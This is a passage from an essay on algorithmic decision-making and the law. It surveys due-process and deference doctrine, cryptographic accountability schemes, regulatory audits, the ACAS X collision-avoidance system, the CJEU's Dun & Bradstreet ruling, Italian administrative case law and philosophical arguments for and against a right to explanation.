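A refused applicant needs the second figure, and an agency that disclosed only the first would make its refusals look much more reliable than they were. A court could fix this fairly easily by requiring error rates for refusals. Even then, the applicant would learn that about four in ten refusals were wrong, but not whether theirs was one of them.

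Coglianese and Lehr can reply that due process has always been about the reliability of procedures. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court said that the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions, should determine which procedures the government must follow. It added in a footnote that to assess a procedure's fairness fully, one must "also consider the overall rate of error". "Also" suggests that the error rate is one consideration among several. In *Goldberg*, the Court said that the decision-maker should state the reasons for the determination and indicate the evidence relied on. Being told that a system is usually right gives applicants a reason to trust it, but that reason would be the same for everyone the system refused.

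The applicant's own data make up for some of this. An applicant who finds another pilot's medical record in their file can have it removed, and the FAA can run the system again to see whether the answer changes, without anyone having to understand the model. Correcting the file is harder when it contains thousands of readings from training flights, because the applicant can't tell which are worth checking, and some possible errors are matters of judgment, such as whether a hard landing was the instructor's fault.

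Coglianese and Lehr also show how a figure for the whole group can mislead an individual. In one version of the pilot example, the system wrongly rejects 30 per cent more people when it cannot use age, so a refused applicant might blame their age. Yet shuffling the age data might have only a 5 per cent chance of changing that applicant's result. Coglianese and Lehr say the figure for the individual will typically be far more valuable for understanding what happened, but they don't include it in the legal minimum.

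Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, takes a stricter view of due process. He warns that black-box models put people's rights at risk when governments use them in decisions about liberty or property (Duke Law, 2026). The *Mathews* balance can also support his view. If a model that people can read is about as accurate as the forest, using it would place little burden on the government and would make individual errors easier to find. The argument is weaker where the forest is much more accurate, because the readable model would then make more of the errors that due process is meant to prevent.

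### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Coglianese and Lehr's argument relies heavily on judges deferring to agencies. They cite a count of 64 arbitrary-and-capricious cases in the Supreme Court since 1982, of which agencies won more than 90 per cent, and decisions under which judges should be especially deferential about scientific predictions. They concede that courts have so far deferred to human experts, and that an automated system might deserve less deference.

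In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference. The National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* explains that *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* overruled the 1984 *Chevron* decision, which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling does not directly affect the deference an agency would need for a technical forecast. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) argues that arbitrary-and-capricious review should remain highly deferential, and warns that judges may otherwise replace an agency's policy judgment with their own.

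A Supreme Court decision about environmental impact statements, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), supports the same conclusion. In the newsletter Recasting Regulations, the lawyer Michael Pepson suggests the decision may show how the Court will separate questions of law from exercises of agency discretion, which judges review more leniently.

An algorithm's objective can raise both legal and technical questions. Suppose an agency must pay benefits to people who are disabled, and trains a system to predict which claims its staff would have approved. The agency has then treated "disabled" as meaning "likely to have been approved in the past". Whether the statute allows that is a question of law, and since *Loper Bright* the agency's view no longer binds the court. The court may still defer to the agency on technical matters, such as how well the system predicts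 approvals. The objective, the main thing Coglianese and Lehr want agencies to disclose, is therefore easier to challenge than when they wrote. Agencies keep more freedom where Congress has left the choice to them.

Craig (2025) found that after *Loper Bright* the lower courts invalidated new rules almost 84 per cent of the time, but treated other agency actions, especially orders, quite differently. Many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without that ruling. The figure is consistent with the 90 per cent success rate, which comes from another court, a longer period and a single legal test. Craig's findings suggest that the FAA would run more risk in adopting the licensing system by regulation than in refusing a particular applicant. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a research and advocacy group, studied the first 14 months after the ruling and found that lower courts were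 still struggling to apply it.

### Officials' minds and machines

Courts ordinarily review the reasons an agency gave for a decision and do not question officials about how they reached it. Coglianese and Lehr infer that judges need not examine how an algorithm reached its result either.

But the rule about officials only excuses the government from proving that its stated reason was the real one. An examiner who refused a licence would still have to give a written reason, such as "you failed to recover from a stall", which the applicant could compare with the flight recording. The rule also has exceptions. In June 2019, a few months after their article appeared, the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived.

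Philosophers have also debated more broadly whether people hold machines to a double standard. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) points out that human decisions are often opaque too. It quotes a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven one. The checker may not know that appearance mattered, and people who are wrong about their own motives are good at inventing reasons afterwards. The paper therefore objects to rules that require access to an algorithm's internal workings, since nobody requires similar access to a judge's brain.

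They do support a right to explanation, though, of the kind people give one another. Such explanations rely on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals instead of by mechanism. Even after months of thought, a person usually explains a decision in a few sentences, naming the decisive factor and saying why it mattered. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, likewise recommends keeping the existing human standard for administrative decisions, so that people can question the agency in ordinary language. If the FAA used a forest of 500 trees, equal treatment on these terms would not require it to explain the trees, but it would have to name what counted against the applicant, which it cannot do by disclosing only an objective and an error rate.

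Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in some situations. They argue that when a technical detail makes a device malfunction, people can understand the fault only through an explanation of how the device works. Suppose a flight recorder logs altitude in metres and the licensing system reads the numbers as feet. A flight at 3,000 feet would appear to be at 914 feet. Saying that the system refused the applicant because it "believed" they flew dangerously low could sound like a good reason, but it would hide the fault. The applicant might notice this mistake in the disclosed data, but if the fault were inside the model, the data would look normal.

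The Regulatory Review offers another reason to treat machines differently. Courts tolerate hidden human motives because government cannot do without people, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower laws protect those who report misconduct. The argument from necessity is persuasive where human examiners do the job about as well as the system. But if the system licensed fewer dangerous pilots and rejected fewer safe ones, keeping the human examiners would also harm people, and Coglianese and Lai would count that harm.

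## The view that proofs and tests can replace understanding

Some writers think a regulator doesn't need to understand a system as long as it has good evidence of what the system does. They doubt that either the formula or an intuitive account is the best evidence, because the formula may be unreadable and a plausible account may be wrong. Proofs and tests can work even on a model that no one can understand.

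Coglianese and Lehr mention cryptographic proof as one way for an agency to show that its program ran correctly. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) build a scheme around such proofs in *Accountable Algorithms*.

### A rule in a sealed envelope

Kroll and colleagues think it naive to expect published source code to prove that an agency applied the same rule to everyone. If the system learns from data, the code shows the training method but not the resulting rule. A tax authority that published the signs it uses to detect fraud would help cheats avoid detection. People who read a published rule can still wonder whether the agency applied it to them. That worry is reasonable, because many places in the United States require certified voting software, but officials have often used uncertified updates.

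The scheme is meant to guarantee that the agency fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and then applied the same rule to everyone. The article calls this procedural regularity. The scheme works like this for the bank's linear formula.

Before anyone applies for a loan, the bank puts the formula and the cut-off of 60 into a file and computes a "commitment" from it, which is a short string of characters. If the cryptography is sound, nobody can work out the file from the string, and the bank cannot later find a different file that matches it. The bank publishes the string somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper.

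The applicant from the earlier example then applies with debts of 10 and scores 53, so the bank refuses the loan. It publishes two more commitments, one to the applicant's figures and one to the refusal.

Finally, the bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the figures in the second, gives the result in the third. Anyone can check the proof without learning that the bank takes off 1.5 points for each thousand of debt.

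A loan officer who wanted to help a friend with identical figures could secretly cut the weight on debts from 1.5 to 0.5. The friend would score 63 and get the loan, but the officer could not produce a valid proof connecting that approval to the published commitment. In a lawsuit, the court could order the bank to open the envelopes. If the bank refused, the court could assume that the contents would damage the bank's case, much as American courts may already do when someone destroys evidence.

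Random choices need an extra precaution because a system's owner can repeat a draw thousands of times until it gives the result they want. Kroll and colleagues propose that the system derive all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, or "seed", that no interested party controls. The precaution matters for the forest as well as for lotteries, because different random draws can produce different models of about equal accuracy, as Breiman found. A bank that could choose its own seed could keep retraining until it found a model it preferred for reasons other than accuracy.

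The proofs can cover any program, including the forest of 500 trees, though according to the article they can be inefficient for some applications. They do not make the forest easier to understand or show that the figures in the second envelope are correct. If the applicant owed 5 and the bank recorded 10, the bank could still prove that it had followed its rule. To fix the error, it would have to open that envelope for the applicant, correct the figure and run the formula again.

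### A bad rule, faithfully followed

One objection is that a bank can apply a bad rule consistently. If the sealed formula took ten points off everyone born in a certain district, every refusal would still come with a valid proof that the bank had followed the formula.

Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that a program can match its specification exactly even though the specification is unlawful. But their scheme makes a bad rule easier to challenge. A court that opens the envelope knows it is seeing the rule the bank used, not one the bank revised after the complaint arrived. The bank can also prove some facts about the rule while keeping it secret, such as that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed.

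That proof does not rule out bias. The bank's formula would pass immediately because it does not contain gender. But if women in the area had moved house more recently than men on average, the four points per year at an address would still give them lower scores. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, Pauline Kim (2017) similarly argues that bias often comes from broader social processes, not the code, so constraints set in advance cannot guarantee its absence.

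Anyone who relies on proofs must also know which ones to ask for. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. A commitment could have shown that a car ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, but this would not have exposed the cheating. Regulators needed proof that the software treated the two situations the same way, and they would have thought to demand it only if they already suspected cheating.

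So the objection succeeds against the view that sealed commitments are enough. It is weaker against the broader view that proofs and tests can replace understanding, because a regulator can also test how a rule affects people, although the regulator then has to decide what to test for.

### Simple models or audited complex ones

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study that decision mathematically as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender has the data and chooses the model. The regulator limits that choice and has a slightly different goal from the lender's, such as a smaller gap in approval rates between ethnic groups.

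The key assumption is that the regulator cannot examine a complex model in full, either because the model has too many parameters or because the lender is entitled to keep it secret. The regulator sees only a simplified description, the linear formula that best approximates the model's scores using a few variables. It can either permit only models simple enough to examine in full, or permit complex models and reject those whose simplified description looks wrong.

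Permitting only simple models gives the regulator full control but makes predictions worse. Blattner and colleagues prove that this can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the regulator's disagreement with the lender. If the two disagree about one identifiable thing, the regulator can audit only that. If they disagree about nearly everything, no short description will cover all the ways the lender's model differs from what the regulator wants.

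The kind of audit also matters. Many explanation tools pick out the variables that best summarise a model's average behaviour, which in the bank's forest might be income and debts. Years at an address might hardly affect most scores but differ a lot between ethnic groups. A general summary would omit this variable, though an auditor worried about discrimination should check it first. The economists find that general-purpose tools are usually inefficient for this reason, and that tools aimed at the suspected conflict do better.

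They tried this on American credit data, with a simulated regulator and a lender who used boosted trees and more than 500 facts about each of over 200,000 borrowers. The gap below is how much more likely the lender was to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple models only | 3.5 points |
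| Complex model, general audit | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted audit | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. In another version, where the regulator wanted scores that would hold up in a bad economy, the audited complex models again beat the simple one.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a readable model must be safer, but they depend on which readable model is used for comparison. Here it was a linear regression on a few key variables, which is a weak representative of readable models. Liu and colleagues' ten rules kept most of the accuracy of a much larger ensemble, and a regulator could permit something like that. The targeted audit also works only if the regulator has correctly guessed where the lender's interests differ from its own. Finally, the analysis includes only what the lender and the regulator want, so it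 gives no value to a refused applicant's chance to spot a mistake in the file.

### Explanations as a false safeguard

Blattner and colleagues use explanations as a tool for regulators, but Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen think lawmakers expect far too much of them. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), they object to after-the-fact explanations, in which a separate method produces a simplified description of what a complex model did. A Canadian bill of 2022 would have required companies to give "the reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction, which Babic and Cohen argue these methods often cannot supply.

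One problem is that different methods can explain the same decision differently. For the applicant who scored 53 in the forest, one method might attribute the score mainly to debts and another to the short time at the address. An applicant who pays off the debts because of the first explanation may be refused again.

They also call the methods "insincere-by-design", because a method that runs after the decision may not identify what actually produced it. This matters for blame, because people usually need to know a loan officer's actual reasons to judge whether the officer acted badly. A story that somebody else wrote afterwards would not help. A law that accepts such stories appears to protect people but gives them little protection.

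The argument is weaker against a counterfactual explanation that the bank has checked by rerunning the forest. If the forest approves the same applicant with debts of 5, then lower debts would have changed the result, although many other changes might have done so too.

Babic and Cohen think that interpretable models can give real reasons, though they are sometimes less accurate, and that lawmakers should address this trade-off openly. They do not conclude that proofs and tests are enough, so a legislature could accept their whole argument and still ban the random forest.

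### An aircraft system computed from costs

Aviation is the best example of a field that accepted an optimised system on the basis of tests. Since the 1980s, large aircraft have come to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. People wrote its rules by hand over many years, but the rules were still not easy to understand. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2010) described some of them in a report on the system as rules "whose justification has been lost".

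For its replacement, ACAS X, engineers did not write the rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how a computer worked them out from a list of costs. A near collision has a very large cost. Issuing an alert has a small one, and so does strengthening an alert or reversing its direction. The computer also has a model of where the aircraft are likely to go next and how quickly pilots respond. It then calculates the expected cost of each action in each situation:

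J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × lowest J available in s′

Here s is the current situation, a is an action such as "climb", and C is the immediate cost. T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ one step later, and the sum runs over all possible s′. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. With up to 10 million situations, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The result is a table of about 300 megabytes, in which the aircraft looks up the lowest-cost action once a second.

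Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 10 to an alert. If the risk of a near collision is 2 per cent without an alert and 0.1 per cent with one, the expected penalty is 200 for staying silent and 20 (10 + 10) for alerting, so the system alerts. If the risk is 0.05 per cent without an alert and 0.01 per cent with one, the expected penalty is 5 for staying silent and 11 (1 + 10) for alerting, so the system stays silent.

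The engineers had complete formal knowledge of this system, because they chose the penalties, knew the procedure and held the entire table, but they still could not foresee how it would behave. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that the first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and failed to resolve the danger. Presumably the system calculated each time that reversing was worth the penalty. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. By the ninth version, reversals were about two-thirds less common than under TCAS.

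That first version was substantially safer than TCAS overall. If an agency had published only the system's cost function and collision rate, its record would have looked excellent, and nobody would have learned about the ten reversals. The engineers found them because they knew that reversals confuse pilots, counted them separately and examined hundreds of encounters by hand.

Other faults came from what the costs and models left out. In 2012 the system issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, an increase of more than a third, because the model used for the optimisation did not include such approaches. Some oddities turned out to be improvements. A simplified version of the logic sometimes delayed its alert when two aircraft were at nearly the same height, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain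 that waiting to see which aircraft ends up higher can be better than giving an instruction that the system may have to reverse.

Holland and colleagues tested TCAS and ACAS X in simulation, using millions of encounters generated from nine months of American radar data and more than 100,000 real ones recorded around busy airports. With TCAS, the risk of a near collision was 3.6 per cent of the risk without any system, and with ACAS X it was about 1.5 per cent. Both figures include near collisions that the systems themselves caused. According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an undated page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, simulations for the whole family of systems have since covered billions of flight hours.

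Mathematical proofs also exist, though they cover less than one might expect. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that checking the real table directly is infeasible because it would mean considering at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead define "safe regions", the conditions under which an instruction is certain to keep the aircraft apart. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of one theorem: if the aircraft start in a safe situation and the system issues only instructions that pass the safe-region test, they will never collide. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates part of it.

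Someone has to check separately that every instruction in the table passes the test, because the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also depends on assumptions, including how quickly pilots react. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one crew to climb and they followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead. A proof that assumes pilots obey TCAS would not cover that case. The 2021 paper makes the mathematics more realistic by letting the two pilots decide independently.

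Aviation bodies later accepted ACAS X, so people can trust a table with lives without understanding it completely. But the engineers understood a great deal. They knew what confuses pilots, could plot the table's advice for any given type of encounter, and could usually find out why something looked wrong. They could also run the same encounter with and without an alert and compare the results, whereas a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Nearly everyone on board also wants the same thing from the system, unlike a bank and its applicants.

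### Less explainable models in banks

Financial regulators are now considering something similar for lending and insurance. In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting firms use a complex model that does not fully meet explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The proposal is not the institution's official position.

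Such a waiver would apply only where the shortfall in explainability is limited, and regulators would consider how risky the use is. A firm might have to justify its choice by comparing the complex model with simpler ones in various scenarios. It would then test repeatedly whether the outputs stay consistent, possibly with outside testers, and monitor them in use. An automatic "circuit breaker" would halt the model in extreme conditions, and the firm would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if it found a serious flaw.

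The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a bank gains when its model underestimates risk. It suggests allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or setting an output floor. If the standard method required 100 million euros and the floor were 80 per cent, a bank whose model calculated 60 million would still have to hold 80 million. The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody discovers the flaw.

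Not every regulator goes this far. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms that a model from an outside supplier is unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it. There is also some doubt about how often the trade-off arises. The paper cites a Canadian report that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones, so it is sensible to require a firm to demonstrate the improvement first.

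Most of these safeguards protect the bank and the financial system. An output floor does not help someone whose loan application the model wrongly rejected, and a single refusal is unlikely to trigger a circuit breaker. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want the rules on models to cover what firms owe their customers, including simple explanations of how a model contributed to a decision and a way to complain about it.

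## The view that the person affected is owed an account they can use

Some courts and philosophers hold that the affected person should understand the decision well enough to dispute it or to do better next time. The leading authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

### The refused phone contract

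A mobile operator in Austria turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet, which sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more.

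In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against a company that had given CK a score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling was final, but the company supplied nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

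CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna. Its judges needed to know exactly what to order, so they appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose at least the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

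The judges had reason to want information CK could check, because what she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. They asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether the person must be able to use it to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way", whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

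### Why the Court thought a formula was not enough

The Court first compared the wording of Article 15 of the GDPR in different languages. In Dutch and Portuguese the information must be useful, and in Romanian it must be relevant. The English "meaningful" can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value to them. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the article's purpose, which is mainly to let people use their right to contest an automated decision. People who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot use that right fully.

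The court concluded that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It used recital 71 to interpret the duty in Article 15, so the judgment largely vindicates Selbst and Powles over Wachter and her co-authors.

To meet this duty, a company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The German text, which is in the language of the case, adds "and in what way", as a summary on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch shows. The English translation of that paragraph omits those words, though the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), includes them. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty, because neither would be concise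 and intelligible enough. The complexity of the operations does not excuse a company from explaining them.

This rules out sending an applicant all 500 trees of the bank's forest. The annotated linear formula is probably still acceptable, because the Court objected to complex formulas and this one has only three terms.

Because of the words "actually applied", the company must explain any difference between the assessment behind CK's refusal and the one it described to her. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, but it suggested that the Vienna judges could find it enough for the company to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

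### Trade secrets go to the judge

In 2014, by contrast, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the public's interest in transparency under the data protection law of the time (Blasek, 2025). Austrian law also generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a general rule like Austria's. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. A judge can therefore study the formula even if CK never receives it.

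### Who can demand the explanation

Later decisions have dealt more with who may demand an explanation than with what it must contain. Credit agencies calculate scores, but other companies decide whether to offer a contract. In a 2023 case about Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency, the Court of Justice held that scoring itself counts as an automated decision if the other company's action depends decisively on the score. The affected person usually doesn't know whether the company relied on the score to that extent.

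In April 2025 a regional court in Bayreuth held that when a company pays for a credit agency's scoring service, judges should presume that the score decisively influenced the company's decision unless the agency shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). In August 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 must explain the scoring procedures it actually applied, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, which also reports a ruling against Schufa in Wiesbaden.

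Austria's highest administrative court has been stricter. In a case from June 2026, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019 and could have automatically refused him payment by invoice or instalments if the score was bad. The lower court thought that possibility was enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned its decision because nobody had established that an automated decision about the man had taken place.

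On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside rulings in four cases against Schufa, which a court in Dresden must now rehear (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether the company made its decision depend decisively on the score. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, adds that Schufa does not have to disclose anything more for now, but that the judgment strengthens consumers' position on proof.

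In these cases, Schufa had sent the claimants tables listing their scores, the probability that they would pay, and the types of data it had used with the default risk for each, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026). The claimants also wanted to know the method. The tables are easier to use than a formula, but a person could not work out from them which change in their record would have produced a better score. A further difficulty is that Schufa comprehensively reformed its scoring in March 2026, as *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026) explains. Someone disputing an older score needs an explanation of the old method, and even a perfect one might not help them get a better score under the new method.

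### The teachers sent to the wrong provinces

Italy's highest administrative court had dealt with a similar problem six years before the Luxembourg judgment, in a case about a program that assigned teachers to schools. In 2015 the education ministry offered permanent jobs to thousands of teachers under a national recruitment plan. The claimants taught in upper secondary schools around Bari. The program gave them posts in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught, and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the plan, lower-ranked teachers got the subjects they wanted in their home province.

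The Consiglio di Stato (2019), or Council of State, ruled for the teachers. The judges thought public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate large, routine procedures that leave no room for discretion. But they regarded the program's rule as an administrative rule written by people in mathematical form, which had to meet the same standards as any other.

They required the authority to disclose who created the algorithm and how, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The "technical formula" must also come with explanations that translate it into the underlying "legal rule" and make it readable for citizens and judges. A judge must be able to check how the authority built the program and entered the data, and whether the rule itself is reasonable.

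In this case there was a simple legal rule. The 2015 statute required the ministry to go through the provinces in each teacher's order of preference and, within each province, to go through the types of post in the same way. A teacher who put Bari first should get a suitable post there if one was free when their turn came. The results seemed to contradict this, and nobody could explain why. The judges held that being unable to understand how the program had assigned the posts was enough in itself to invalidate the procedure.

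The program may not have been entirely at fault. The second phase filled posts that were not part of the first, so even correct software could have left the higher-ranked teachers worse off. The judges treated the two phases as one procedure because teachers had submitted a single application for both. An expert with the code could have determined whether the program followed the statute, but a teacher would also have needed the explanation to tell whether the software or the plan was to blame.

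The requirement is much harder to apply to a system that learns from data. An authority can translate a formula back into a legal rule if programmers wrote the code from that rule. If the ministry had trained a random forest on past assignments, there might be no legal rule to recover. The judgment mentions deep learning only briefly, as a case where officials must keep testing and updating the algorithm.

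Later Italian rulings have varied. In 2022 a tribunal in Naples held that even a non-technical user must be able to understand the mechanism, according to Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples*. In 2023 a tribunal in Rome classed the software that assigns substitute teachers as a private-law act by an employer, according to Marongiu's *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships* (2023). The 2019 reasoning treats the software as an administrative act, so it may not extend to software classed this way.

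### What would have had to be different

The Luxembourg suggestion about different data resembles one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell made in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They recommended counterfactual explanations, which describe how changing a model's inputs would change its output.

The refused applicant, with an income of 40, debts of 10 and two years at the current address, fell seven points short of the cut-off of 60. The bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had had an income of 54, debts of about 5.3, or 3.75 years at the address, with everything else unchanged:

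- 14 more in income × 0.5 = 7 points
- 4.67 less in debts × 1.5 = 7 points
- 1.75 more years × 4 = 7 points

This explanation is short, and the applicant can act on it without knowing any algebra. It may also help them notice a wrong debt figure in the bank's file, which a letter that mentioned only income would not reveal.

There are many other possible answers. An income of 44, debts of 8 and six more months at the address would also add seven points. A program therefore needs some way of choosing among them, usually by looking for the smallest change:

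find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≥ 60

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is a changed version of it, and f is the scoring rule. Which change is "closest" depends on the choice of scale, because thousands of euros and years are different units. Measured as a percentage of the applicant's present figures, the changes are 35 per cent for income, 47 per cent for debts and 88 per cent for years, so income is closest. If the bank instead divides each change by the typical difference between applicants, say 20 for income, 4 for debts and 5 for years, the results are 0.7, 1.17 and 0.35. Years at the address is then closest, and the same refusal gets a different explanation.

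The advice can also fail if something else changes. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 54 in another city. They now meet the bank's condition on income but have no years at their new address, so their score is 40 + 27 − 15 + 0 = 52, one point lower than before. If the applicant instead waits 21 months, the bank may have replaced its formula by then.

A more serious problem is that the bank can leave out data that counted against the applicant. Suppose its rule also took ten points off anyone born in a certain district. An applicant from there would score 43 and would need an income of 74. The bank might sensibly list only things applicants can change, so its letter would give accurate advice about income without mentioning the district. This seems to fall short of the Luxembourg judgment, under which people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A court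 that accepts counterfactuals should therefore also ask for a list of the data used.

How much a counterfactual discloses about the model depends on the model. If the applicant knows that the rule is linear and has the score, the cut-off and all three figures above, they can calculate every weight in the formula and the starting 40 points. The bank would then have disclosed what it might regard as a trade secret. With the forest, each counterfactual describes only one point. If the forest would approve debts of 5, it might still refuse debts of 3, because its trees need not always treat lower debts as better.

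### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to those with power over them and to plan their lives around the rules. Her starting example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. He could not have obeyed rules he did not know, and he cannot challenge a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

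Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, be necessary for that protection, and impose burdens that are tolerable to everyone. She argues that self-advocacy meets the first condition wherever people cannot avoid an institution that has power over important parts of their lives. Such institutions can include private bodies and bureaucracies that use no computers.

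People need different information for different uses. To influence a rule or challenge its application, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know the rule and general facts about what causes the outcomes it rewards. This information differs from a counterfactual about the model. The bank's applicant might learn that people who reduce their debts become more likely to repay, and that the bank rewards lower debts. Vredenburgh thinks advice of this kind discourages gaming, since people improve what matters instead of a proxy for it.

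One of her examples shows that formal knowledge of a general method can be enough. An Australian system checked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would attribute 1,000 dollars to every fortnight and might flag the person for wrongly claiming benefits while out of work. The rule was easy to understand, so once campaigners publicised it, people could see the mistake and correct it without a personal explanation.

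### Objections to the right

Vredenburgh devotes much of the article to a dilemma about cost. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most people, while a simple one may leave out what they need. Tailoring explanations to each person could solve this but would be very expensive. She answers that decision-makers need only describe their rules at a high level, and that people should have free access to experts who can interpret the rules for them, much as a caseworker helps someone apply for benefits.

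The second half of that answer is more persuasive than the first. A high-level description of the bank's forest might be a short list of rules like the one Liu and colleagues extracted, which would mislead some applicants. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only abstract and slightly inaccurate descriptions. She would rule out systems that leave people unable to understand how to meet the criteria when an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, but would allow more abstraction when it distributes benefits. She cites American law as treating credit as an entitlement, so on her view a bank might have to give up the forest.

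Vredenburgh's own example of Kyle Behm raises a further difficulty. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. He never got an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father and would not recognise such evidence as important. That is true, but it is at least as good a reason to provide free lawyers as to require explanations. An adviser who had seen the same test result in dozens of files might not need the employer's reasons to begin a complaint.

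In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary from MINT, the research group with which both are affiliated, reports their view that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. If an independent office rechecked every refused loan and corrected the errors, for example, applicants might gain little from an explanation. But the office would have to know which records were wrong, and often only the applicant knows that a debt recorded as 10 is really 5. The objection is therefore stronger against a universal right than against a right for people who hold information the decision-maker lacks.

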